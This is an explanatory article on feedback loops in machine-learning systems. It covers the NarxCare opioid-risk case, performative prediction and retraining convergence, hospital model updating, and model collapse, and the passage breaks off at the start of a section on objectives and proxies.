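# Designing machine-learning components for feedback loops: checking how predictions change what they predict

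## What does it mean to treat feedback loops as a design concern?

A machine-learning system has a feedback loop when someone acts on its predictions, the action changes something in the world, and the change shows up in data the system later receives. Lenders, police forces, hospitals and online platforms all act on predictions in ways that could create one. Most software tests examine a system as it is on the day of the test, but a loop's effect may become visible only after long use. In 2023, three computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University proposed that teams consider feedback loops while they are still designing the *ML component*, the part of a larger software system that learns from data and outputs predictions.

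### The NarxCare loop

*Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) centres its argument on NarxCare, a product that American doctors and pharmacists consult before prescribing or dispensing opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare converts each patient's history into scores between 000 and 999, using data from a state's prescription drug monitoring programme, a database to which pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense. More than 20 states use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*.

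They worry that undertreating a patient's pain can raise the patient's risk score, which then leads to more undertreatment. People metabolise drugs at rates that differ by up to a factor of 17, so a dose that suits most patients leaves some in pain. If a cautious doctor gives one of these patients too little, the patient may try a second doctor or pharmacy. The extra visits raise the risk score, and the next doctor sees the higher score and refuses to prescribe. The patient ends up with untreated pain and a record that looks like drug abuse.

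The *model* is the formula that converts a patient's record into a score. Each input to the formula, such as the number of pharmacies a patient has used in the past year, is a *feature*, and together the inputs make up the feature set. The *objective* is the quantity that developers train or select a model to maximise or minimise. For the overdose score, they wanted a formula that would separate just over 5,000 people who had died of an unintentional overdose from 500,000 patients who had not, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024). The objective did not include pain relief. The *decision-maker* is the doctor or pharmacist who reads the score. If that person refuses a prescription whenever the score passes, say, 500, then 500 is the *decision threshold*. NarxCare doesn't set one, so any threshold comes from a clinic's policy or a doctor's habit. The *environment* is everyone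 and everything outside the system that these decisions can affect, including patients, other doctors, pharmacies and the state database.

The real product differs from this sketch in ways that matter for the loop. NarxCare shows two kinds of score. The Overdose Risk Score comes from a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that weights its inputs to estimate how likely an outcome is) with ten inputs. The number of pharmacies carries 10.10% of the weight and overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions carry 6.05%, but the number of doctors isn't among the ten. It counts only in the Narx Scores, which use no machine learning and rank a patient against other patients in the state on prescribers, pharmacies, dose and overlapping days. An older tutorial for the product, *Overdose Risk Score*, links the number of providers to overdose risk, so Biswas and colleagues may have had an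 earlier version in mind. They also drew criminal records, medical claims and payment method among the inputs, but Bamboo Health states that NarxCare uses none of these.

More important, both kinds of score are based on prescriptions that a pharmacy has filled, so a visit that ends in a refusal should not change them. The score rises when a second doctor agrees to prescribe and the patient fills the prescription, and the higher score then counts against the patient at the third doctor's office.

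The manual's example tables allow a rough calculation of one turn of the loop. Suppose a patient's whole history falls in the past two months. If that patient had three prescribers, two pharmacies and six days of overlapping prescriptions instead of one prescriber and one pharmacy, the Narx Score for opioids would be 60 or 70 points higher out of 999, even with the same total dose. This calculation uses illustrative tables and doesn't show how a doctor would respond. Bamboo Health tells users that no score should be the sole justification for giving or withholding a drug, and the strength of the loop depends a good deal on whether they follow that advice.

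### The framework and the proposal

Biswas and colleagues generalise the case into a framework with five parts. The model produces a prediction. A *decision policy* turns the prediction into a decision; here, it is however doctors go from a score to a prescription. The environment has a *state*, meaning all the relevant facts about the population at one moment, such as age, opioid use and pharmacy visits. A *transition function* gives the next state from the present state and the decision. Finally, a *projection function* picks out the part of the state that the model receives as input. With s for the state, x for the input and d for the decision, one round looks like this:

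```
x(t)   = Projection( s(t) )
d(t)   = Policy( Model( x(t) ) )
s(t+1) = Transition( s(t), d(t) )
```

Pain, for example, is part of the state, but the projection drops it because no pharmacy reports it. In the transition function, a patient's pain this month affects whether they use a second pharmacy next month, and the projection keeps that pharmacy use. So a quantity can drive the loop even if the model never receives it as input.

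Choosing a feature means choosing part of the projection, which a development team controls completely. But the transition function describes how patients and doctors behave, so the team has to make assumptions about it, using hand-written rules or data. An explicit set of these assumptions is called an *environment model*. For simplicity, Biswas and colleagues treat the transition function as deterministic, so that the same state and decision always lead to the same next state, but they note that a probabilistic version would usually suit better. They suggest running the whole framework forward as a simulation, which they expect to be useful even when the environment model is rough. A later tool called FairSense does this for questions of fairness.

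Biswas and colleagues want developers to treat feedback loops "as a first-class concept in ML component design". When selecting a feature or an optimisation function (the objective), they write, "we should evaluate how predictions may influence the environment." For NarxCare, they ask whether it is appropriate to optimise a model for fewer cases of opioid use disorder in an area, given that a system could reach that goal by gradually cutting off patients with chronic pain. They also note that the developers picked 12 out of 70 available variables, and they want each evaluated for its possible contribution to a loop. They mention the decision threshold separately, alongside retraining frequency, as something that may contribute to a loop, but they don't include it in the recommendation.

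All of this comes from a four-page workshop position paper by Biswas and colleagues, who ran no experiments or simulations and measured nothing about NarxCare patients. The loop in their example is a hypothesis whose steps are each plausible. The framework is best understood as a way to write down such a hypothesis so that someone can check each step.

### Effects, loops and drift

A *performative effect* is a change in people, records or outcomes that comes from using a model's predictions. It becomes a feedback loop only if it returns to the system through later inputs or training data. People often use "feedback loop" for any influence a prediction has on the world, which is too broad to be useful in design. Suppose a lender charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push the applicant into default. This is a harmful performative effect, but there is no loop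 if the lender never sees the applicant again and never uses the default to retrain or evaluate its model. A design review should probably consider both performative effects and feedback loops. A team can break a loop by cutting its return path, but that doesn't help an applicant who has already defaulted.

The lending case is also a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that makes the predicted outcome more likely. A *self-defeating prediction* makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a high overdose score leads a doctor to supervise a patient closely and the overdose never happens. Both terms describe how a prediction affects its outcome, and neither implies that the effect feeds back into the model.

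Loops also differ in whether they reinforce or oppose a change in the system's output. In a *self-reinforcing* loop, a change leads to a further change in the same direction. The NarxCare case has this form, and so does predictive policing as usually described, where more patrols in a neighbourhood lead to more recorded arrests there, which attract more patrols. (Biswas and colleagues define a self-reinforcing loop as one where an increase in the input results in an increase in the output. Taken literally, that fits a single pass through almost any model, so readers have to assume that the output also feeds back into the input.) In a *stabilising* loop, the change that comes back opposes the original one. Engineers build these loops on purpose, as in a thermostat.

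Engineers call self-reinforcing loops positive feedback and stabilising loops negative feedback, which causes confusion because other writers use "negative" to mean harmful. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) also warn that self-reinforcing loops don't always grow without limit, and stabilising loops don't always settle. A self-reinforcing loop can settle at a fixed point if the response weakens as the quantity grows, as it does in NarxCare. In the manual's example table for the past two months, the first prescriber adds 19 percentile points, the second 17, the third 15 and the sixth 10. The scale also has a ceiling, so the patient's score would level off. But it might level off at a score for which no doctor will prescribe, which is mathematically stable but terrible for the patient. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer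 to ask whether a system converges, and whether the state it converges to is desirable.

Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. If a pharmacy chain closes half its branches or a state caps opioid prescriptions, patients' records start to look different. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, discusses changes in the external world separately from feedback loops, but the two can be impossible to tell apart in the records. Bamboo Health's manual gives the example of a man with mild back pain who saw 17 prescribers in one year. According to the manual, he may attend a clinic where the staff rotate, or he may have poor access to care and rely on emergency departments. A patient whom doctors keep turning away because of a high score could produce much the same record.

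A change in the records is performative, at least in part, if they would have looked different had nobody used the score. Otherwise, it is drift. The framework's simplified transition function takes only the old state and the decision as arguments, so anyone using it to study real data would have to add an argument for outside shocks. Retraining on fresh data is a natural response to drift, but if the model helped produce the shift, the fresh data carry the model's influence into the next version.

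### Where a loop closes

Once a team knows that a loop exists, the classification by Pagan and colleagues helps it decide which part of the system to examine. The classification sorts loops by the point where the decision feeds back into the system, which it treats as a pipeline. A person with certain real characteristics enters the system, and someone measures those characteristics imperfectly, as features. The model predicts an outcome from the features, and a threshold turns the prediction into a decision. Later, the outcome may become known and join the data for training or evaluating the next model. The decision can affect every stage except the prediction step, which only applies the formula. This gives five loops, and lending can illustrate all of them.

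| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | People from a group with many refusals stop applying for loans |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Getting or not getting a loan changes the applicant's actual ability to repay later debts |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it |
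| ML model | The data for training or evaluation | The lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan |
| Outcome | The result the model is meant to predict | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The example in the ML model row is called *selective labels*, which means that the data contain outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision. As in the interest-rate example above, the effect in the outcome row forms a loop only if the lender reuses the outcome, for instance in retraining.

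The line between the individual loop and the feature loop is the hardest to draw. An applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a credit score changes the record but not their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues call this kind of loop *adversarial*, because the person reacts strategically to get a better decision. Cramming for an admissions test is similar, whereas learning the subject changes the student's actual ability. Pagan and colleagues concede that much of the research blurs this distinction, with models that describe a change in real qualifications when the writers mean a change in the measurements. The framework of Biswas and colleagues doesn't separate the two either, since it treats both as changes of state. The distinction matters a lot for design, because a feature becomes a worse measurement when the record changes and the person doesn't. When the person really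 has changed, the measurement may still be accurate, but the decision has affected that person's life.

In these terms, the NarxCare case is mainly a feature loop, because new prescribers and pharmacies change the record. It could also be an individual loop if untreated pain pushes a patient towards illegal drugs and a real overdose risk. It isn't an ML model loop as described. The training data for the overdose score date from 2013 to 2016, so new refusals change the formula's inputs but not the formula, unless Bamboo Health refits it. One decision can feed several loops at once, and Pagan and colleagues point out that the loops may behave in more complicated ways together than any one does alone.

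They checked the scheme against 24 papers, and every loop in those papers fitted one of the five types. This is decent evidence that the scheme covers the loops studied in algorithmic fairness research, but weaker evidence that it covers those in deployed systems, since loops that no paper has described may be different.

None of the five feedback loops is harmful by definition. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups that recommended an item to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from the group that was already larger. The group with the lower average interest shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. The feature version started with a measurement error that understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale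 from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. This improvement depends on new observations being accurate, which a lender or a hospital can't assume. Where they are accurate, removing the loop would make the system less fair.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worried about loops in machine-learning systems for years before 2023. Sculley and colleagues wrote about *technical debt*, the later maintenance work that results from building software quickly, and counted feedback loops among its sources. They used "analysis debt" to describe the difficulty of predicting, before release, how a model will behave. In a *direct* loop, the ML model loop in the table, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They thought direct loops take a lot of work to analyse but are familiar to statisticians,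 and that a team can reduce them by making some decisions at random or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A *hold-out group* consists of people whom a team deliberately leaves outside that influence so that their outcomes can serve as a comparison.

They considered *hidden* loops the more difficult case. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world, possibly without either team knowing. For example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what users click, and the second then adapts to the new clicks. The systems can even belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' stock-market models set off each other's trades. The five-way classification would show which part of a system such a loop affects, such as its features, but not how the effect reached it. A team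 that examines only its own component could easily miss the loop.

The phrase "first-class" is older still. Programmers call something first-class when a language lets them name it, store it and pass it between parts of a program like any ordinary value. In software design, the phrase more loosely means that designers give something an explicit place in their models and documents instead of leaving it as a by-product of other choices. Brun, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues (2009) used it in this sense in *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops*, which is about software that adjusts itself while running, such as a group of web servers that reacts to surges in traffic. They observed that earlier projects had built feedback into their systems, but that the loops themselves "were hidden or abstracted". They wanted developers to identify, record and resolve questions about every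 loop, such as how often it takes a measurement, how reliable its sensors are, and whether its adjustments interfere with those of other loops.

Biswas and colleagues extend this demand to unintended loops, where it is much harder to meet. The builders of a self-adjusting server system can draw its loop because they put it there, but a team working on an opioid score would have to guess what patients do after a refusal and how the next doctor interprets the result. For a feature like the number of pharmacies, the team could at least record who acts on the score, how their actions might change the count, in which direction, and what data would reveal the change. Biswas and colleagues don't prescribe a form for this record or give a rule for when a feature that feeds a loop must be removed. The right rule isn't obvious, since dropping the pharmacy count might weaken the loop but also remove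 a real warning sign of overdose.

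## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

When a team retrains a model on data the model has influenced, the retrained model influences the data for the next retraining. Over many retrainings, the model may converge, oscillate or diverge, depending on how strongly people respond to its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general theory of this process, and most later work uses its definitions.

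### Stable models and optimal models

Developers normally assume that their data come from a fixed distribution, so that each combination of features and outcome keeps turning up equally often. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, written D(θ). The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a logistic regression, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the model with those parameters. A *loss* is a penalty for a wrong prediction. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

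```
PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)
```

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training ignores the effect on the data: it takes the records as they are and finds the parameters with the lowest loss. Repeated retraining does this again and again, each time on data that the previous version helped to produce:

```
θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D( θ(t) )
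```

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A team can check stability by comparing models on one set of data, but to check optimality it would have to compare every model on the data that model would produce, and most of those data don't exist. In general, neither property implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

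Suppose a lender uses a single estimate θ of the chance of default for a group of similar borrowers, and charges more interest when θ is higher. Higher payments cause more defaults, so the actual chance of default is 0.2 + 0.6θ. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The estimate that minimizes this loss on any set of records is the default rate in those records.

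The lender's old records come from a time when everyone paid the lowest interest rate and 20% defaulted, so its first model predicts a 20% default rate. The lender raises interest a little in response, and 32% default. The retrained model predicts 32%, and the default rate rises to 39.2%. Further retraining moves both the prediction and the default rate towards 50%, where they match and retraining no longer changes the model.

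| Estimate in use (θ) | Resulting default rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.244 |
| 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

Retraining therefore settles on the worst available estimate. The best estimates are 0 and 1, although both are unstable and wrong for many borrowers.

The average loss has two parts: the unpredictability of the outcome, and the squared gap between the estimate and the true default rate. At θ = 0 these are 0.16 and 0.04. At θ = 0.5 the gap is zero, but each loan now has a 50% chance of default, so the unpredictability is 0.25. Retraining keeps closing the gap while making defaults harder to predict.

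The lender wouldn't notice this from its usual comparison. On the records collected under the first model, the old estimate of 0.2 has a loss of 0.232 and the new estimate of 0.32 has a loss of about 0.218, so the update looks like an improvement. Once the lender deploys the new estimate, its loss rises to 0.244, which is higher than the old estimate's 0.232.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues states that retraining converges to a single stable model if

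```
sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness
```

*Sensitivity* is how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both are treated as piles of earth. In the lending example, raising θ by 0.1 makes 6 more borrowers in 100 default, so the sensitivity is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6.

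*Strong convexity* measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, which is the best model. The steeper the curve, the less a slight change in the data can move that point. *Smoothness* is a cap on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change, so a larger number means a less smooth loss. When the number is large, a small shift in the data can change the model a lot.

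The proof compares two versions of a model over one round of retraining. The data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity times the difference between the models. Retraining on each set of data gives two new models, which differ by at most that bound times the ratio of smoothness to strong convexity. If the sensitivity times this ratio is below 1, every round shrinks the difference, so the sequence of models must converge to one point.

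For squared error, smoothness and strong convexity are both 2, so the condition is that the sensitivity is below 1. The lending example meets this condition, but its estimate converges to 0.5, the worst possible value. Each retraining multiplies the distance to 0.5 by 0.6, and after seven retrainings the estimate is within 0.01 of it.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models when the loss is strongly convex. The limit is twice the sensitivity, multiplied by a cap on how fast the loss changes with the data and divided by the strong convexity. A smaller limit is more reassuring for retraining. In the lending example the limit is 0.6, but every estimate between 0 and 1 is already within 0.5 of the stable one, so the theorem rules out none of them. The researchers were aware of such cases, since a separate result in the same paper shows that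 performative risk can be concave instead of convex even when retraining converges.

Whether the stable point is good or bad depends on how strongly the default rate responds to the estimate θ. If the default rate were 0.35 + 0.3θ, retraining would still settle at 0.5, with the same risk of 0.25. But estimates of 0 and 1 would each have a risk of 0.35, and 0.5 would be the best choice. A lender that only watched its model settle couldn't tell which case it was in.

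Retraining can also fail to converge. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the driving time on a main road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. With a forecast of θ minutes, the drive takes 90 − 1.2θ minutes. The sensitivity is 1.2, above the limit of 1. Starting from a forecast of 40, retraining gives 42, then 39.6, 42.5 and 39.0, and each swing is 1.2 times as large as the last. On a real road the swings would eventually stop growing, if only because traffic can't fall below zero. A forecast of 40.9 would be stable and perfectly accurate, but retraining from any other forecast moves further away from it.

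When outcomes respond abruptly to predictions, retraining may have no stable model to converge to. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 1 if the prediction is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. They also show that if the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can cycle at any sensitivity above zero.

Smaller updates sometimes help. If the app moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest observed time, the forecast goes from 40 to 41 to 40.9 and stays there. Halfway steps work here because drivers' reactions move the observed time in the opposite direction to the forecast. If the response were equally strong but self-fulfilling, the forecast would still run away, only more slowly. The general guarantee for gradual updating (*repeated gradient descent*, which takes one small step per round) requires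 a lower sensitivity than the guarantee for full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues leave open whether this reflects a real difference between the methods or a weakness of their proof.

The convergence condition is based on the worst case, so a system that violates it may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using credit records of 18,357 people, in which applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Gradual updating also converged for weak responses, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition. The records were real, but a formula determined how applicants responded, so the simulation tests the mathematics and doesn't measure how sensitive actual borrowers are.

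Two further requirements limit what a team can conclude from the theorem. The finite-sample version needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the second problem by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is reasonable because a borrower reacts to an interest rate and doesn't see the model's weights. The aim is still to find a stable model rather than an optimal one.

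### Retraining in hospitals

In medicine, a prediction is often meant to help prevent the outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) examines naive updating, which means refitting a risk score to new records as if nobody had acted on the old score. It shows that with repeated updates, the score can converge to a value that predicts the risk remaining after doctors respond to that value, or it can alternate between two values.

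Suppose a type of patient has a 50% risk of an emergency without extra care, and doctors give more care when the score is higher, so that a score of ρ brings the risk down to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ρ). The first score, 0.5, comes from records made before the model existed. Doctors respond with a lot of care, and the risk falls to 0.30. Retraining on these outcomes lowers the score to 0.30, so doctors give less care and the risk rises to 0.38. With further retraining, the score settles at about 0.36. This final score matches the actual risk, but more patients have emergencies than under the first score, which overstated the risk by 20 percentage points.

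Now suppose that doctors treat only patients with a score above 0.3, and that treatment cuts the risk to 0.1. The first model gives a score of 0.5, so doctors treat the patients and the recorded risk is 0.1. The retrained model then gives similar patients a score of 0.1, so doctors don't treat them and the recorded risk returns to 0.5. As retraining continues, every second version of the model leads doctors to withhold care from patients who need it.

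Liley and colleagues also point out that a better model can look worse than its predecessor, because doctors prevent more of the events it correctly predicts. One remedy they discuss is a hold-out group whose doctors never see the score. The problem has come up in Scotland, where the health service gives general practitioners a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that the team had to build the fourth version while practitioners could already see the third version's scores and act on them.

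A false alarm can cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. If the doctor believes the prediction and switches from treatment to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct. The next version of the model, trained on that record, learns to predict death for similar patients.

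They simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They began with a model that flagged 20% of survivors as likely to die. Whenever the model flagged a survivor in a new batch of records, they changed the recorded outcome to death with a probability representing the doctor's trust in the model. Then they updated the model and chose a new cut-off to bring the false positive rate back to 20% on the available records. On test data with unaltered outcomes, the false positive rate rose with each update, while the area under the curve, a common accuracy measure, hardly changed. They describe the rise as uncontrollable when the doctor trusts the model completely.

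How fast the false positive rate rose depended heavily on how the team updated the model. It rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of data, and most slowly when updates also included the original training data. Refitting on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended as the best way to handle drift from a change in the hospital's record system, was among the worst methods when there was a feedback loop. A model trained on the earliest records and never updated did worse than a regularly updated one without the loop, but better with it.

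As Adam and colleagues say, their study is a worst-case analysis. It assumes that every false alarm the doctor trusts kills the patient and that no correct alarm saves one. Lower trust slowed the increase a good deal. So did discarding every new record the model had flagged, which came closest to the ideal of discarding only the false ones.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mainly simulate the helpful case, where a correct alarm sometimes saves the patient, so the record shows a dangerous pattern followed by survival. They used a later version of the same Boston database and set the model to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one retraining cut the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly does not flag) from 0.44 to 0.27, and performance then roughly levelled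 off. The journal version reports a 9 to 39% loss in specificity, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

That is a surprisingly large drop for so few changed outcomes, and prevention may not be the only cause. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the survivors whom the model rated as safe would die of neglect. If 10% of patients die, then out of 1,000 patients the model correctly flags 90, and successful alarms prevent four or five of those deaths. It correctly rates about 400 as safe, and four of them die of neglect. Because these four looked healthy, a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must start flagging many more healthy-looking people.

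Researchers in Toronto have since run this kind of simulation with measured values. St. Michael's Hospital has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns staff when a ward patient may be about to deteriorate, since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the outcome. In the simulated setting closest to what they observed, alerts prevented the outcome 10% of the time. They found that a retraining would change the area under the curve by less than 2%, but the losses add up over successive retrainings. This effect is much milder than the one Vaid and colleagues found, though the area under the curve is also the measure that barely changed in the work of Adam and colleagues.

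### House prices and generated text

A price estimate can become true because buyers and sellers believe it. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a website that estimates house prices from a standard Boston housing dataset. Each user relies on the estimate with probability p, the usage rate, and otherwise pays the price in the original data. Users who rely on the estimate choose a random price near it, with a spread set by a second parameter, s. Khritankov calls s "adherence", but a smaller s means that users follow the estimate more closely. The website retrains its model after about every 20 sales, using a sliding window of recent prices.

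Over successive rounds, the model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, drifted towards 1 because the model was increasingly predicting prices it had set. With a usage rate of 0.75, this happened for a simple linear model when s was below 1.25, and for a more flexible model (gradient-boosted trees) only when s was below 0.5. When fewer than half the users relied on the estimates, R² might never reach 1 and could even fall. The linear model started out less accurate but overtook the flexible one within several rounds, so a team comparing the two would have switched to the wrong model.

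Khritankov proposes that a team suspect a loop if p may exceed 0.5 and s may fall below 1. Those cut-offs come from one small simulation and probably won't apply to other systems, but usage and how closely users follow the predictions are worth measuring. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model, in which the algorithm's overconfidence grows from mild to severe as more sellers adopt its prices. Sellers who understand the loop rely less on the estimates, which weakens the loop but doesn't end it. Each seller would like the algorithm to learn from sales it hadn't influenced, but none gains from having their own home's estimate hidden.

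Generative models, which produce text or images, can create a feedback loop even if nobody acts on a prediction, because their output ends up in the next model's training data. Random sampling alone can cause damage. If someone fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the curve and fits again, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, or about 63% over 100 rounds. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a small language model on text generated by the previous version and found a similar loss of rare material. The decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that errors build up when generated data replace the real data but stay bounded when generated data are added to the real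 data. This fits Adam and colleagues' finding that keeping old records helps. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in this research and argued that the most catastrophic forms depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away all the real data.

### Looking for the optimum

A team concerned that the stable model may be a bad one could try to minimise performative risk directly, but it only sees data from models it has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when the map is very smooth. Every method must therefore get information about the map from assumptions or from experiments on the people affected.

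*Performative gradient descent*, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) introduced in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, does some of both. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that lowers its loss, treating the data as fixed. The performative version adds a second term for the change in loss caused by the data responding to the model. In the lending example at θ = 0.2, the usual term is −0.24, which by itself would lead the lender to raise its estimate. The extra term is +0.36, because a higher estimate makes borrowers less predictable. The sum is +0.12, so the lender lowers its estimate instead and continues down to the optimum at 0. From a starting point above 0.5, it would go up to 1. The lender reduces its error by making borrowers more predictable, and whether it should be allowed to steer people this way is a question about its objective.

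To calculate the extra term, the team has to know the general form of the data distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move as the model changes. It estimates how fast the centres move by comparing data from past deployments. This requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. NarxCare's overdose score has 11 parameters, one for each of its ten inputs plus a constant term, so Bamboo Health would need to have released at least 11 earlier versions. The method in this form is infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters.

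Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much a wrong assumption about people's response to predictions can increase a model's risk. Their method first deploys models with randomly chosen parameters and records the resulting data. It then fits a simple formula for the distribution map, such as one in which people's response is proportional to the prediction, and computes the parameters that would be optimal if the formula were true. The chosen model's risk exceeds that of the true optimum by at most twice the sum of a statistical error and a misspecification error. The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. The misspecification error, which comes from the formula being wrong, does not shrink with more data.

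In one example, a team predicts an event whose probability is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but fits a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With plenty of data, β comes out at μ + 0.75η. If μ is 0.1 and η is 0.2, the fitted slope is 0.25 and the method gives θ = 0.75, with a true performative risk of 0.219. Repeated retraining would settle at θ = 0.65, with a risk of 0.228. The real optimum is θ = 1, with a risk of 0.200. Even with the wrong formula, the method gets about a third of the way from the stable point to the optimum.

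*Bandit algorithms* instead learn by trial and error, without assuming anything about how people respond. For one such algorithm, Lin and Zrnic quote an error that shrinks like n to the power −1/(d+1), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 observations and ten parameters, this is 0.43, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 for the statistical error of the plug-in method. This is a strong reason to use some model of people's behaviour, but the guarantee that covers errors in that model is weaker. If 10% of people behave in a way the model doesn't capture, and the loss can't exceed 1, the bound allows an excess risk of 0.4, while the best and worst choices in the lending example differ by only 0.05.

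Random deployment is probably the larger obstacle in practice. A website can show random prices for a day, but a lender would have to charge some groups interest as if they were certain to default, and a hospital would have to give doctors scores it knew were wrong.

### Memory and benefit

The basic theory assumes the environment has no memory. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. The framework of Biswas and colleagues allows for memory, which an analysis of the NarxCare loop has to include because last year's prescribers stay in a patient's record and count toward this year's score.

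Slow adjustment is the easier kind of memory to handle. Suppose borrowers in the lending example move only halfway each round towards the default rate that the current estimate would eventually produce. Retraining from 0.2 then gives 0.26 and 0.308 instead of 0.32 and 0.392, but it still ends at 0.5. Izzo and colleagues describe earlier proofs that retraining converges in such settings under suitable conditions. Slow adjustment causes more trouble for experiments. If the lender has reached 0.5 and tries an estimate of 0 for one round, it sees a default rate of 35%, although keeping the estimate at 0 would eventually bring the rate down to 20%. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), a second paper by the same researchers, adapts performative gradient descent to populations that take time to respond. Permanent changes are harder to handle because where the process ends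 can depend on which models came earlier. For example, a borrower who went bankrupt under last year's model is still bankrupt after the lender restores the previous one.

A more basic objection is that performative risk measures how well a model predicts, not whether people are better off. In the lending example, estimates of 0 and 1 are equally optimal, each with a risk of 0.20, but 20% of borrowers default under one and 80% under the other. A team could add the harm of a default to the loss, but it would still be comparing models only with each other. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. The default rate without a model might be 10% or 60%, and the same estimates would still count as stable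 and optimal.

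## How can the choice of objective create a feedback loop?

An objective can create a feedback loop in two ways. The first involves a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a team actually wants. When a system acts to raise the proxy, people's behaviour changes, and the proxy may rise without any gain in what the team wants. The second can happen without a proxy. If a team wants only accurate predictions, a model can become more accurate by making people easier to predict.

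Proxies are hard to avoid. NarxCare's developers could count overdose deaths but had no record of pain. A news site can count clicks more easily than it can find out what readers value, and a chatbot company can count thumbs-up ratings more easily than it can tell whether the advice was good. A feedback loop forms when the news site trains on its clicks, because readers click on whatever it shows most prominently, so the next version shows more of the same.

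Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performative effects are broader, since they can occur without anyone trying to manipulate a measure, as with the traffic forecast.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split performative risk into two parts. Suppose a model φ is in use and a team is thinking of replacing it with a model θ:

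```
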